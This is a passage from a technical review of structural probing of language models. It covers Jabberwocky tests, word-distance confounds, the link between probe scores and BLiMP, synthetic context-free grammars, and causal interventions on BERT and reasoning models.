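In "The dog she adopted barked", a probe could link "dog" to "barked" because BERT's vectors record that "dog" is the subject of "barked", or because the two words are related in meaning. Treebank sentences rarely separate these explanations, since words that depend on each other also tend to fit together in meaning and stand close together. The scores that favour hyperbolic and RBF probes come from treebank sentences, so they could reflect syntax or better use of these other cues. Researchers have built sentences that separate syntax from such cues, but the main studies of this kind all use linear projections with Euclidean distance.

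### Nonsense words with intact grammar

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in 1,398 English treebank sentences with invented words, wherever they had one of the right grammatical form. "The dog she adopts barks" might become "The blick she drobes snerps". They left the other words, the word order and the syntax tree unchanged. They call the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

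They trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions, using the large BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models. One was the structural probe. The other was the perceptron probe, which Hall Maudslay and colleagues called a "parser" in 2020 and which differs from the structural probe only in its loss.

The perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. It still beat every baseline, and on BERT it scored 20.4 points higher than context-free word vectors combined with position vectors.

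The structural probe's DSpr scores came closer to the baselines. The strongest simple baseline ignores the words and returns a tree made of the most common edges for sentences of that length. BERT's lead over it shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of a baseline that links each word to the next.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning and that researchers shouldn't cite them as evidence about syntax. They don't conclude that BERT lacks syntax. The probes' lower scores on nonsense sentences might reflect a weakness of the probes. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but there were too few invented words to do this.

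The fall probably overstates how much the probes depend on meaning, because replacing a real word with an invented one also removes information about its word class, which is part of grammar. "Barks" can be a noun or a verb, but it appears often enough in BERT's training data for the model to learn how it is usually used. With "snerps", only the ending and the context indicate the word class. Language models also split unfamiliar words into pieces, and the probes used only the vector of the first piece, while the ending may be in a later one.

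Test sentences that combine familiar words absurdly, such as Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", would remove plausibility but keep word class. The closest evidence is from a 2025 study by Diego-Simón and colleagues, which measured how improbable each word was under the language model. A word's improbability had little effect on whether a probe found its links, either in treebank sentences or in generated ones with randomly chosen words. This suggests that the probes still work on implausible sentences if the words are familiar, and that much of the Jabberwocky effect comes from losing what the model has learned about each word's grammar.

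### Nearby words and interfering nouns

Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested whether probes are misled by the positions of words. They trained structural and polar probes (the latter also use angles to predict the type and direction of each link) on the English Web Treebank, with activations from layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They then tested the probes on 80,000 generated sentences of three main kinds:

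| Structure | Example | What changes with more nesting |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The mouse by the cat moves | The main subject and verb move apart, with more nouns between them |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat chases moves | Outer subjects and verbs move apart, while the innermost pair stays adjacent |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the mouse moves | The tree gets deeper, but each subject stays next to its verb |

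Another set of sentences put adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", which adds distance without adding another noun. A separation of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's.

In right-branching sentences, where the distance between subject and verb is constant, accuracy fell with depth and partly recovered at the deepest level. In centre-embedded sentences, accuracy rose with depth, because the deepest subject and verb are also the closest together. For this innermost pair, distances between the raw activations did as well as the trained probes, so training a projection did not help.

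Interfering nouns caused the clearest failure. With a single prepositional phrase, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe produced more wrong parses than correct ones. It tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat". The link to "mouse" is correct, but a tree can't contain a closed loop, so a parse with both links can't include the true link between the two nouns. BERT-large was somewhat less affected, perhaps because its vector for "mouse" can reflect the later verb.

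The probe found the subject more often when the two nouns differed in number, as in "The mouse by the cats moves", where the verb form rules out "cats". It made more errors when the verb form was ungrammatical. Subject-verb agreement therefore seems to help the probe find the link. Agreement is a grammatical cue, unlike the association between dogs and barking, but a probe that depends on it may still fail when both nouns fit the verb.

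Diego-Simón and colleagues consider several causes. Most dependencies in the training data link neighbouring words, which could bias the projection towards proximity. The models might encode syntax along a curved surface that a linear probe distorts, or might not represent the trees accurately. They recommend trying non-Euclidean probes and training on controlled sentences.

Their results can't separate these causes. If the training data are the cause, a linear probe trained on more long links should improve, and a hyperbolic probe trained on the original data could well have the same bias. If the linear probe still fails after such training and a nonlinear one succeeds, the form of the probe is a better explanation. The training and test sentences would need different structures, because a probe could otherwise learn the word positions in a few templates. These sentences are too short for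 a lack of room in flat space to be a plausible cause.

### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

Even if a probe ignored all these cues, its score might have little to do with how well a model handles grammar. Agarwal and colleagues found no clear link between probe scores and grammatical choices across 32 models. They tested those choices with BLiMP, which has 67 test suites of 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in a pair differ minimally, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable one the higher probability.

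For each model, they took the layer where a probe worked best on the Penn Treebank and applied the probe to BLiMP's acceptable sentences. They then fitted a straight line that predicted the model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score:

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

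None of the slopes is statistically significant, but with only 32 models, the test could easily miss a modest relationship. The p-value for the structural probe implies a 95% confidence interval for the slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30. This rules out a strong link, but a model with ten more points of UUAS could still plausibly have three more points of BLiMP accuracy.

Better models might also have vectors that are easier to probe for any property, which would produce a correlation unrelated to syntax. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe to recover distances between the words' GloVe vectors, which are the same in every context. The probe compared only words with the same part of speech, so it could not benefit from word class.

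When they split BLiMP into its 13 grammatical phenomena, the structural and orthogonal probes predicted accuracy on only one, the agreement of words like "himself" with their antecedents. This correlation remained when they added the control probe to the regression. However, the control probe alone predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, although its training contained no information about grammar. With so many phenomena and probes, one correlation is weak evidence that a model's syntax explains its behaviour.

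For individual sentences in four difficult suites, they also identified the link that seemed most relevant to the choice, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four suites, the two tests, finding this link and choosing the right sentence, gave different results in about 40–60% of cases for most models. Whether these rates mean the tests are unrelated depends on how often each one succeeds. If both succeed half the time, their results will differ in half of all cases by chance. The published rates are hard to interpret without this baseline.

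This design could help choose between probes only if their scores ranked the models differently. Suppose a hyperbolic probe scored four points higher than a Euclidean one on every model. All the dots in the plot would move by the same amount, and the slope and R² would stay the same. The hyperbolic probe would predict behaviour better only if it gained more on models that do well on BLiMP.

### Why the link might be missing

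A model might represent a grammatical relation correctly but fail to use it when answering. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested this with pairs like "John told Mary to leave", where Mary leaves, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John does. On the "promise" type, Qwen3-14B Instruct chose the right paraphrase for only 14 of 24 items, in three languages. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal states identified who leaves in all 24.

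The classifier's score is optimistic, because there are so few items and Lu and colleagues report the best result over all layers and several combinations of word vectors. The gap still shows that a wrong answer doesn't always mean the information is missing. The relation being tested, who leaves, is also absent from a basic dependency tree. The sentences with "told" and "promised" have the same tree, with "John", "Mary" and "leave" attached to the verb in the same way, so a probe could recover both trees perfectly without distinguishing who leaves.

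The layer at which a structure forms may also matter. *Derivational Probing* (2025) used structural probes on BERT to estimate the layer at which the main verb's links appear. In a test of subject–verb agreement with interfering nouns, these links formed too early in BERT-base's failures and too late in BERT-large's, which suggests that the optimal range of layers lies in between. However, the two models failed on only 16 and 17 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and the effects went in opposite directions, so this hypothesis needs a larger test. A model's best UUAS, the score that Agarwal and colleagues used, would not show a difference in where the links form.

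BLiMP may also be a poor match for what the probes measure. Some of its tests concern word forms or the interpretation of quantifiers, and a model can know a verb's irregular past tense without representing the sentence's whole tree. But the probes predicted accuracy no better on subject–verb agreement, which depends directly on a link in the tree, so the mismatch is a less convincing explanation there.

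### Distinctions that dependency trees omit

The remaining possibility is that dependency grammar is the wrong standard to test against. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* tests whether probe distances reflect distinctions from Minimalist syntax, a theory in Chomsky's generative tradition. In this theory, a speaker's grammar builds a sentence in stages called phases, and later operations can't access most of the contents of a completed phase. A clause with a tensed verb, such as "he ate", forms a phase that contains both its subject and its verb.

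The study trained structural probes on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and applied them to 1,000 sets of three questions. It measured the distance between the second subject ("him" or "he") and its verb, which is one edge in the dependency tree in all three:

| Question | Change in probe distance |
|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | (baseline) |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 0.08 to 0.31 longer |
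| What did she think he ate? | 0.10 to 0.29 shorter |

The ranges span the models' medians, each taken over the layers with a significant effect. Every model showed both changes in most of its layers. The differences are modest compared with the baseline distance, but nothing in the tree would explain any difference.

Phase theory alone doesn't predict this pattern, since it concerns grammatical operations and not distances between vectors. The study also assumes that words inside the same completed phase have more similar representations. It must further assume that sharing a clause increases the similarity between "he" and "ate" more than another phase boundary between them reduces it.

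Simpler explanations account for part of the result. "To" separates "him" from "eat", and the 2025 benchmark showed that probes respond strongly to word distance. But the words are adjacent in both "he ate" and "him eat", so proximity can't explain why the third distance is shorter than the first. The form "he" and the past tense might explain it, because they mark the two words as subject and verb more clearly than "him eat" does.

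A check that used "expect" in both questions ("What did she expect he ate?") rules out the choice of main verb as the reason for the difference between the second and third rows. But proximity also predicts that difference. In four of the 13 models, the median distance for "he ate" was no longer shorter than in the baseline. In eight models, an intervention that left the words unchanged produced the full pattern that phase theory predicts, which is harder to attribute to surface form.

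The probe distances contain information beyond the annotated tree, whether or not phases are the right description of it. A probe that fitted the annotation perfectly would give a distance of 1 in all three questions and hide the difference. A probe that scores higher against dependency trees therefore doesn't always describe the model more accurately.

If probe results show no link to behaviour because dependency trees are the wrong target, this weakens both the case against probing and the case for nonlinear probes, since the higher scores of hyperbolic and RBF probes only reflect a closer match to those trees.

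### A test of the extra points

It is unknown whether these extra points would also appear on controlled sentences. The question is especially relevant to Chen and colleagues' Poincaré probe, which gained most on long sentences and long dependencies. In a treebank, long dependencies also differ from short ones in grammatical type and vocabulary. The sentences with added adverbs vary only the distance between subject and verb, so they could show whether the hyperbolic probe handles distance itself better.

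A fair comparison would train matched Euclidean and Poincaré probes on the same ordinary sentences, then test both on new ordinary sentences, Jabberwocky versions of them, and the generated sentences with adverbs and interfering nouns. Suppose the Euclidean probe scored 80 on the new ordinary sentences and 65 on the Jabberwocky versions, and the Poincaré probe scored 84 on the ordinary sentences. If the Poincaré probe scored 69 on the Jabberwocky versions, its lead would not depend on familiar words, but if it scored 65, the lead would have come from information that the invented words removed.

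Jabberwocky sentences keep their function words and word order, so if one probe still outperforms the other on them, it could be because it uses those cues better. Both probes would also need to be tested on an untrained network's embeddings of the same sentences.

For the RBF probe, the comparison would test the training, because the kernel can't change the tree recovered with a given matrix. Training that concentrates on which words are linked might favour pairs of words that often occur together. The published Jabberwocky results can't show whether it does, because Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored their two probes on different measures. Reporting both UUAS and DSpr for every probe would make their scores comparable. A Euclidean probe trained with tree distances capped at 2 would show whether any such weakness arises without a kernel.

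## Synthetic grammars and interventions

When a probe's output differs from a treebank, the error may be in the annotation rather than the probe. Synthetic languages remove this doubt because the experimenter writes the grammar and knows which rules produced every string. Interventions alter a model's vectors and measure how its output changes, which tests whether the model uses the information a probe can extract.

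### Grammar symbols in trained transformers

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on strings from context-free grammars. Such a grammar starts from a root symbol and repeatedly replaces each symbol with a short sequence of others until only tokens remain. Their hardest grammars have seven levels, from the root to the tokens, with three symbols at every level below the root. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, so a string can have up to 3⁶ = 729 tokens. Different symbols can produce similar stretches of tokens, and recovering the tree generally requires comparing possible parses across the whole string. They chose grammars this difficult because a model with only about 100,000 parameters can learn a grammar extracted from the Penn Treebank.

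The models had the size of GPT-2 small and saw only the strings, never the trees. They learned to complete strings grammatically most of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a probe to name the symbols above each token in the tree. For token i, its scores are

G_i = Σ_r Σ_k w_{r,i→k} f_r(h_k)

Here h_k is the last-layer vector at position k, each f_r is a linear function with one output per grammar symbol, and the weights w depend only on the positions i and k. The probe can use every vector in the string, but it only takes weighted sums of their entries and never multiplies entries together. It therefore tests for a linear readout, a stricter requirement than the structural probe's.

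On the hardest grammar, the probe named the following percentages of symbols correctly:

| Model | Level above the tokens | Next level up | Middle level | Next level up | Level below the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2 with rotary position encoding | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

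The random network's scores are well above the 33% expected from guessing among three equally likely symbols. Near the root, position alone predicts much of the answer. In Allen-Zhu and Li's example grammar, three of the four rules for the root begin with the same symbol. Training still raises the rotary model's score by about 26 points at the top level and 51 in the middle.

DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, does worst at the top two levels. Both models learn by filling in hidden tokens, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a token's neighbours are usually enough for this. They conclude that such models don't learn deep structure well. But they didn't try a nonlinear probe, so DeBERTa might store the symbols at those levels in a form that a linear probe can't read.

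The same kind of probe also finds where constituents end, a constituent being the stretch of tokens that one symbol produces. Knowing the ends at every level is enough to draw the whole tree. All tokens in these grammars are equally deep, so the tree distance between two tokens is twice the number of levels, counting the tokens' own, at which they belong to different constituents. Two tokens belong to different constituents at a given level exactly when a constituent of that level ends between them. Tree distance can therefore be calculated from the constituent ends that affine probes find, even though no affine function of two embeddings can return it. Calling a tree "linearly encoded" in this readout sense doesn't imply that its distances are linearly encoded too.

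GPT-2's vectors don't reflect later tokens, so the vector of a constituent's first token can't always determine which symbol the constituent belongs to. The probe could identify the symbol accurately from the last token's vector, alone or with those of its two neighbours. Tokens at the ends of constituents also attended more to the nearest ends of other constituents. This pattern resembles dynamic programming, the standard way to parse such strings, which builds the analysis of a long stretch from those of shorter ones, but it is only a correlation between attention and structure.

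### Symbols that appear during training

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) tracked grammar symbols across the model's layers and during training. The grammar came from a family of random grammars introduced in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026). This grammar had three layers of rules and eight symbols at each level, and a symbol could expand into either two or three others. Three neighbouring symbols can therefore match a rule by coincidence even when they belong to different constituents.

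The inside-outside algorithm deals with such coincidences in two passes. The inside pass works upwards from the tokens and calculates how probable each stretch of them would be if a given symbol had produced it. The outside pass works back down and uses the rest of the sentence to discount analyses that don't fit. Parley trained transformers to predict the last token of a sentence, a task for which this algorithm gives the best possible prediction.

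The probes were multinomial logistic classifiers, which apply a softmax to affine scores Wh + b of a single vector h. The vector came from the residual stream, the running representation that every layer of a transformer takes as input and adds to. The readout is therefore linear, and it uses a subspace of at most seven dimensions, out of the vector's 256 or 512, because choosing among eight symbols depends only on the differences between their eight scores.

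The models improved in stages, and at each stage the probes could decode another symbol. Of the symbols tested, the one nearest the root, which covers the first nine tokens, became decodable only in the final stage. In models with 6 and 12 layers, the probe could decode it from about the middle layer onwards, and later layers improved the prediction of the last token. An inside pass and an outside pass would run in the same order. When every training sentence had the same tree shape, which makes parsing unnecessary, a three-layer model showed no such division between earlier and later layers.

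The earlier checkpoints serve as a control, because the same probe couldn't decode the highest symbol from them. Parley didn't alter the symbols to see whether the predictions would change, so the evidence that the model uses them is their timing. Parley also notes that the study did not examine how the transformer encodes the information. A successful classifier shows that affine scores can separate the symbols, but the vectors could still be arranged in many ways.

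### What a transformer could store

A mathematical construction shows that the transformer architecture allows grammar to be encoded linearly. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers grammars without recursion, in which every token lies d steps below the root and all the rules for a given symbol have the same length. For any such grammar, the paper specifies the weights of a transformer that assigns arbitrarily little probability to ungrammatical next words. This transformer has d transformer blocks followed by 5d + 7 simpler feedforward layers.

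Each block parses one level. Its attention heads collect the parts of a constituent, and its feedforward network looks up which symbol could have produced them. The block writes this symbol into an unused coordinate without overwriting the results for lower levels. The finished vector has d coordinates, one for each level, for every possible tree shape.

All the symbols of a level use the same coordinate and differ only in its value. Suppose three symbols have the values 1, 2 and 3. A classifier with three competing affine scores can distinguish them, but no single threshold on the coordinate separates the middle symbol from the other two. The construction is therefore linear in the subspace sense and, with competing scores, in the readout sense.

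The subspace depends on the shape of the sentence's tree, whereas a structural probe applies one projection to all sentences. The vector also becomes very wide when there are many shapes. Parley's grammar has 1,872 tree shapes with only three layers of rules. The theorem doesn't cover that grammar, because its symbols have rules of different lengths, but three coordinates per shape would require 5,616 dimensions. Parley's trained models worked with 512 or fewer, so they must have used a more compact code.

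This is an existence result, like the theorem on Pythagorean embeddings. Nandakumar and colleagues do not establish how training would produce such a code. They also give each item its own coordinate, whereas trained models are thought to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

Grammars with recursion are harder. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, explain that, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, transformers with a fixed number of layers can't recognise context-free languages in general. They prove that transformers can do so if some layers repeat about log N times for a string of N tokens and the input includes on the order of N⁶ blank padding symbols. For N = 20, N⁶ is 64 million. This doesn't conflict with the other theorem, which covers grammars without recursion, because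 those generate only finitely many strings. The limit applies to what a transformer can compute, regardless of whether it stores the results linearly.

### Edits that change BERT's parse

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) tested whether BERT's predictions depend on the structure that probes read. They used ambiguous sentences with a hidden word, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog (was/were) falling". "Were" fits if the woman saw that both were falling, and "was" fits if "the dog" begins a new clause. In a second set, the hidden word in "When the dog scratched the vet (…) ran" could be an adverb like "immediately" or a noun or pronoun like "she".

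In one experiment, researchers adjusted BERT's vectors at one layer by gradient descent until a trained probe read out the tree for one of the two interpretations of an ambiguous sentence. They then ran the remaining layers on the altered vectors and checked whether BERT now preferred a word that fitted that tree. They used Hewitt and Manning's depth and distance probes and two nonlinear distance probes, which passed the embeddings through networks with two or three layers.

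Edits with all three distance probes shifted BERT's predictions in the right direction, the nonlinear probes more strongly than the linear one. At every layer from 4 to 21, editing towards the plural tree with the three-layer probe made "were" and "are" more likely than editing towards the singular tree did. Edits with the depth probe had no consistent effect. Tucker and colleagues conclude that BERT uses a representation of syntax that resembles tree distance, and that the usual preference for simple probes may be misleading.

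Some of the effect on "was" and "were" might not involve the tree. In the treebank, verbs whose subject is two joined nouns are usually plural, so an edit that moves the hidden verb towards that tree could also add the feature "plural" directly. The sentences about the vet make this less likely to be the full explanation, because they involve a choice between an adverb and a noun or pronoun.

Nor does the advantage of the nonlinear probes show that BERT uses a nonlinear code. For the structural probe, the gradient of a pair's error with respect to h_i is, up to its sign,

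2BᵀB(h_i − h_j)

Plain gradient descent would therefore move embeddings only within the subspace that B uses. The direction would depend on the other word, so even a successful edit wouldn't reveal an additive direction for syntax. But Tucker and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each coordinate separately and can push the edit out of that subspace. The nonlinear probes, with 1,024 hidden units, didn't confine edits to a narrow subspace. Each edit also continued until the probe's error stopped improving, so different probes could move the embeddings by different amounts. Comparing edits of the same size in the same number of dimensions would show whether nonlinearity itself helps.

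Tucker and colleagues ran the same test on a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. Their probes recovered its syntax well, but the edits had small and inconsistent effects on its answers. The researchers suggest that this model may not use the syntax the probes detect.

Redundancy could also produce this result. If a model stores syntax in several places and a probe relies on only one of them, an edit based on that probe leaves the other copies unchanged, and the model may be using those. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) proposes "dropout probes", which are trained with a different random part of each embedding removed at every step. This pushes the probe to use all the syntactic information available. Redundancy also affects how low-rank probes should be interpreted, since accuracy that stops rising at 64 dimensions could mean the probe has found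 one sufficient copy.

### Removing a tree from a reasoning model

Researchers can delete the subspace that a probe has found instead of editing a representation. Dawes and colleagues did this with trees in the model's prompt, not with syntax. The prompt shows a binary tree with three or seven randomly numbered nodes, and the model has to list the nodes on the shortest path from one to another. Half the tasks add a third node to visit.

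The researchers collected the vectors of the nodes in the model's final answer and reduced them to their ten main directions of variation. Their distance probe projects the reduced vectors onto two to five dimensions and measures the plain Euclidean distance between them. Their depth probe is a linear regression, so it tests whether depth can be read out linearly, which Hewitt and Manning's squared-norm probe did not test.

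On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for reasoning, the distance probe had a mean squared error of 0.40 with five dimensions and 0.41 with two. On the smallest reasoning model and three chat models, the best errors were between 1.23 and 1.34. Always guessing the average distance would give an error of 1.16 if all pairs in a seven-node tree were equally common, which suggests that the probe found little in those four models. The comparison is rough because the pairs on a path are not a representative sample. The depth regression did less well. On the 14-billion-parameter model, its predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the true depths, which corresponds to about 13% of the variance.

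Dawes and colleagues then applied the probes, trained on trees of depth 1 and 2, to trees of depth 3 and 4. When the model answered correctly, predicted and true distances remained highly correlated in the middle and later layers, but the correlation for depth was only about 0.2 to 0.3. They suggest that distance can be inferred from how two nodes' vectors relate to each other, while depth requires a stable reference to the root.

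Word position could explain much of this pattern. A correct answer to a one-step task lists the nodes of a shortest path in order, so the tree distance between any two of them equals the difference between their positions in the list. A probe that uses only position would predict these distances correctly in trees of any depth, but it would learn little about a node's depth in the tree. It would also do worse on wrong answers, as the actual probe did, because position no longer matches tree distance when the path is wrong.

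In two-step tasks, the path can double back. If it runs from one leaf up to the root and down to the first leaf's sibling, the two leaves are four places apart in the list but two edges apart in the tree. Dawes and colleagues show several plots in which repeated visits to a node lie close together, which position alone would not produce. However, they picked these examples for their quality. Their control shuffles the nodes of the tree and doesn't test for position. A probe trained on list positions would be a better control.

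The removal experiment deleted a six-dimensional subspace, with five dimensions for distance and one for depth, while the model generated its answer. In the tree task, this reduced accuracy about as much as deleting the six main directions of variation in the model's reasoning text. Deleting the six main directions for the node tokens reduced it slightly more.

They also repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. There, another language model inferred which reasoning steps depended on which, and the probes learned distance and depth in the resulting graph. The figures are the percentages of previously correct answers that each deletion turned wrong:

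| Deleted | 14B reasoning model | 14B chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth direction | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance subspace | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Depth and distance | 4.40 | 39.02 |

The chat model clearly depends on something in the distance subspace. For the reasoning model, the difference between 5.49% and 2.75% is about ten problems out of 364. Deleting depth and distance together also did less harm than deleting distance alone, so differences of this size may be noise.

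A random subspace is a weak control because the probes search among ten directions that contain about 90% of the variation in most layers, while a random subspace of the full space contains very little of it. Deleting almost any five of those ten directions might do similar damage, whether or not they represent a tree. Probes that searched 50 directions instead of ten were more accurate, but deleting what they found affected the model less. Random subspaces drawn from the same ten directions would be a fairer control.

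On HiBench, a benchmark of tasks about hierarchies, deleting the probe's subspace mostly changed which answers were correct rather than how many. On questions about the common ancestor of two nodes, 17 of the 33 correct answers stayed correct, compared with 24 when a random subspace was deleted. But deleting the probe's subspace also made 16 wrong answers right, so overall accuracy stayed at 40.24%. Dawes and colleagues call the evidence outside the tree task exploratory. That evidence is stronger for the claim that models use these subspaces than for the claim that they use them to represent a tree.

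### Features that aren't single directions

Outside syntax, the best-known counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis is that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) describes this circle and a similar one for the months of the year. Altering the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the models' answers to calendar arithmetic questions, which indicates that the models use the circles.

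A circle contradicts the additive direction meaning. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday is at about 154° to the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector means "one day later". The linear subspace meaning still holds, because the circle lies in a plane. A linear readout of the day's name also works, because each day can have an affine score that is highest at its own point on the circle. An affine readout of the day's number fails, because the number has to drop from 7 back to 1 somewhere on the circle.

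In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás and colleagues reported a more radical exception. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, to repeat the sequence from memory. The smallest networks encoded each token's position by the magnitude of that token's contribution to the vector, not by a separate direction for each position.

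The digits of a decimal number work in a similar way. In 3.57, each digit has its own scale, but they all share one number line. No affine function returns the second digit, because the first digit has a much larger effect on the result. A decoder has to identify the first digit, subtract it and magnify what remains. Such a code contradicts the linear readout meaning for every token except the one with the largest scale, and it rules out a separate subspace for each token. The weaker subspace meaning can still hold, because a projection onto the shared dimensions keeps all the information a nonlinear decoder needs. Additive changes also still work, since adding 0.1 to 3.57 turns the 5 into a 6.

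Larger recurrent networks in the same study used linear representations, and the experiment included no language models. But it shows that training can produce a code that none of the tree probes would decode well. The structural, Poincaré and RBF probes each calculate one distance from a projection, and they cannot remove the component stored at one magnitude before decoding the next.

Using more flexible maps in interventions would be a natural response, but a successful match between a network and an algorithm is evidence for a nonlinear code only if something restricts the map. This follows from Sutter and colleagues' proof about unrestricted maps, which contradicts none of the three meanings of "linearly encoded".

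The nonlinear probes of Tucker and colleagues were somewhat restricted. The proof concerns maps chosen to make the network's behaviour fit the algorithm, whereas these probes were trained only on treebank sentences, not on BERT's predictions, so their edits were not guaranteed to favour the right word. Repeating the experiment with nonlinear probes trained on random trees would show how often flexibility alone produces edits that do.
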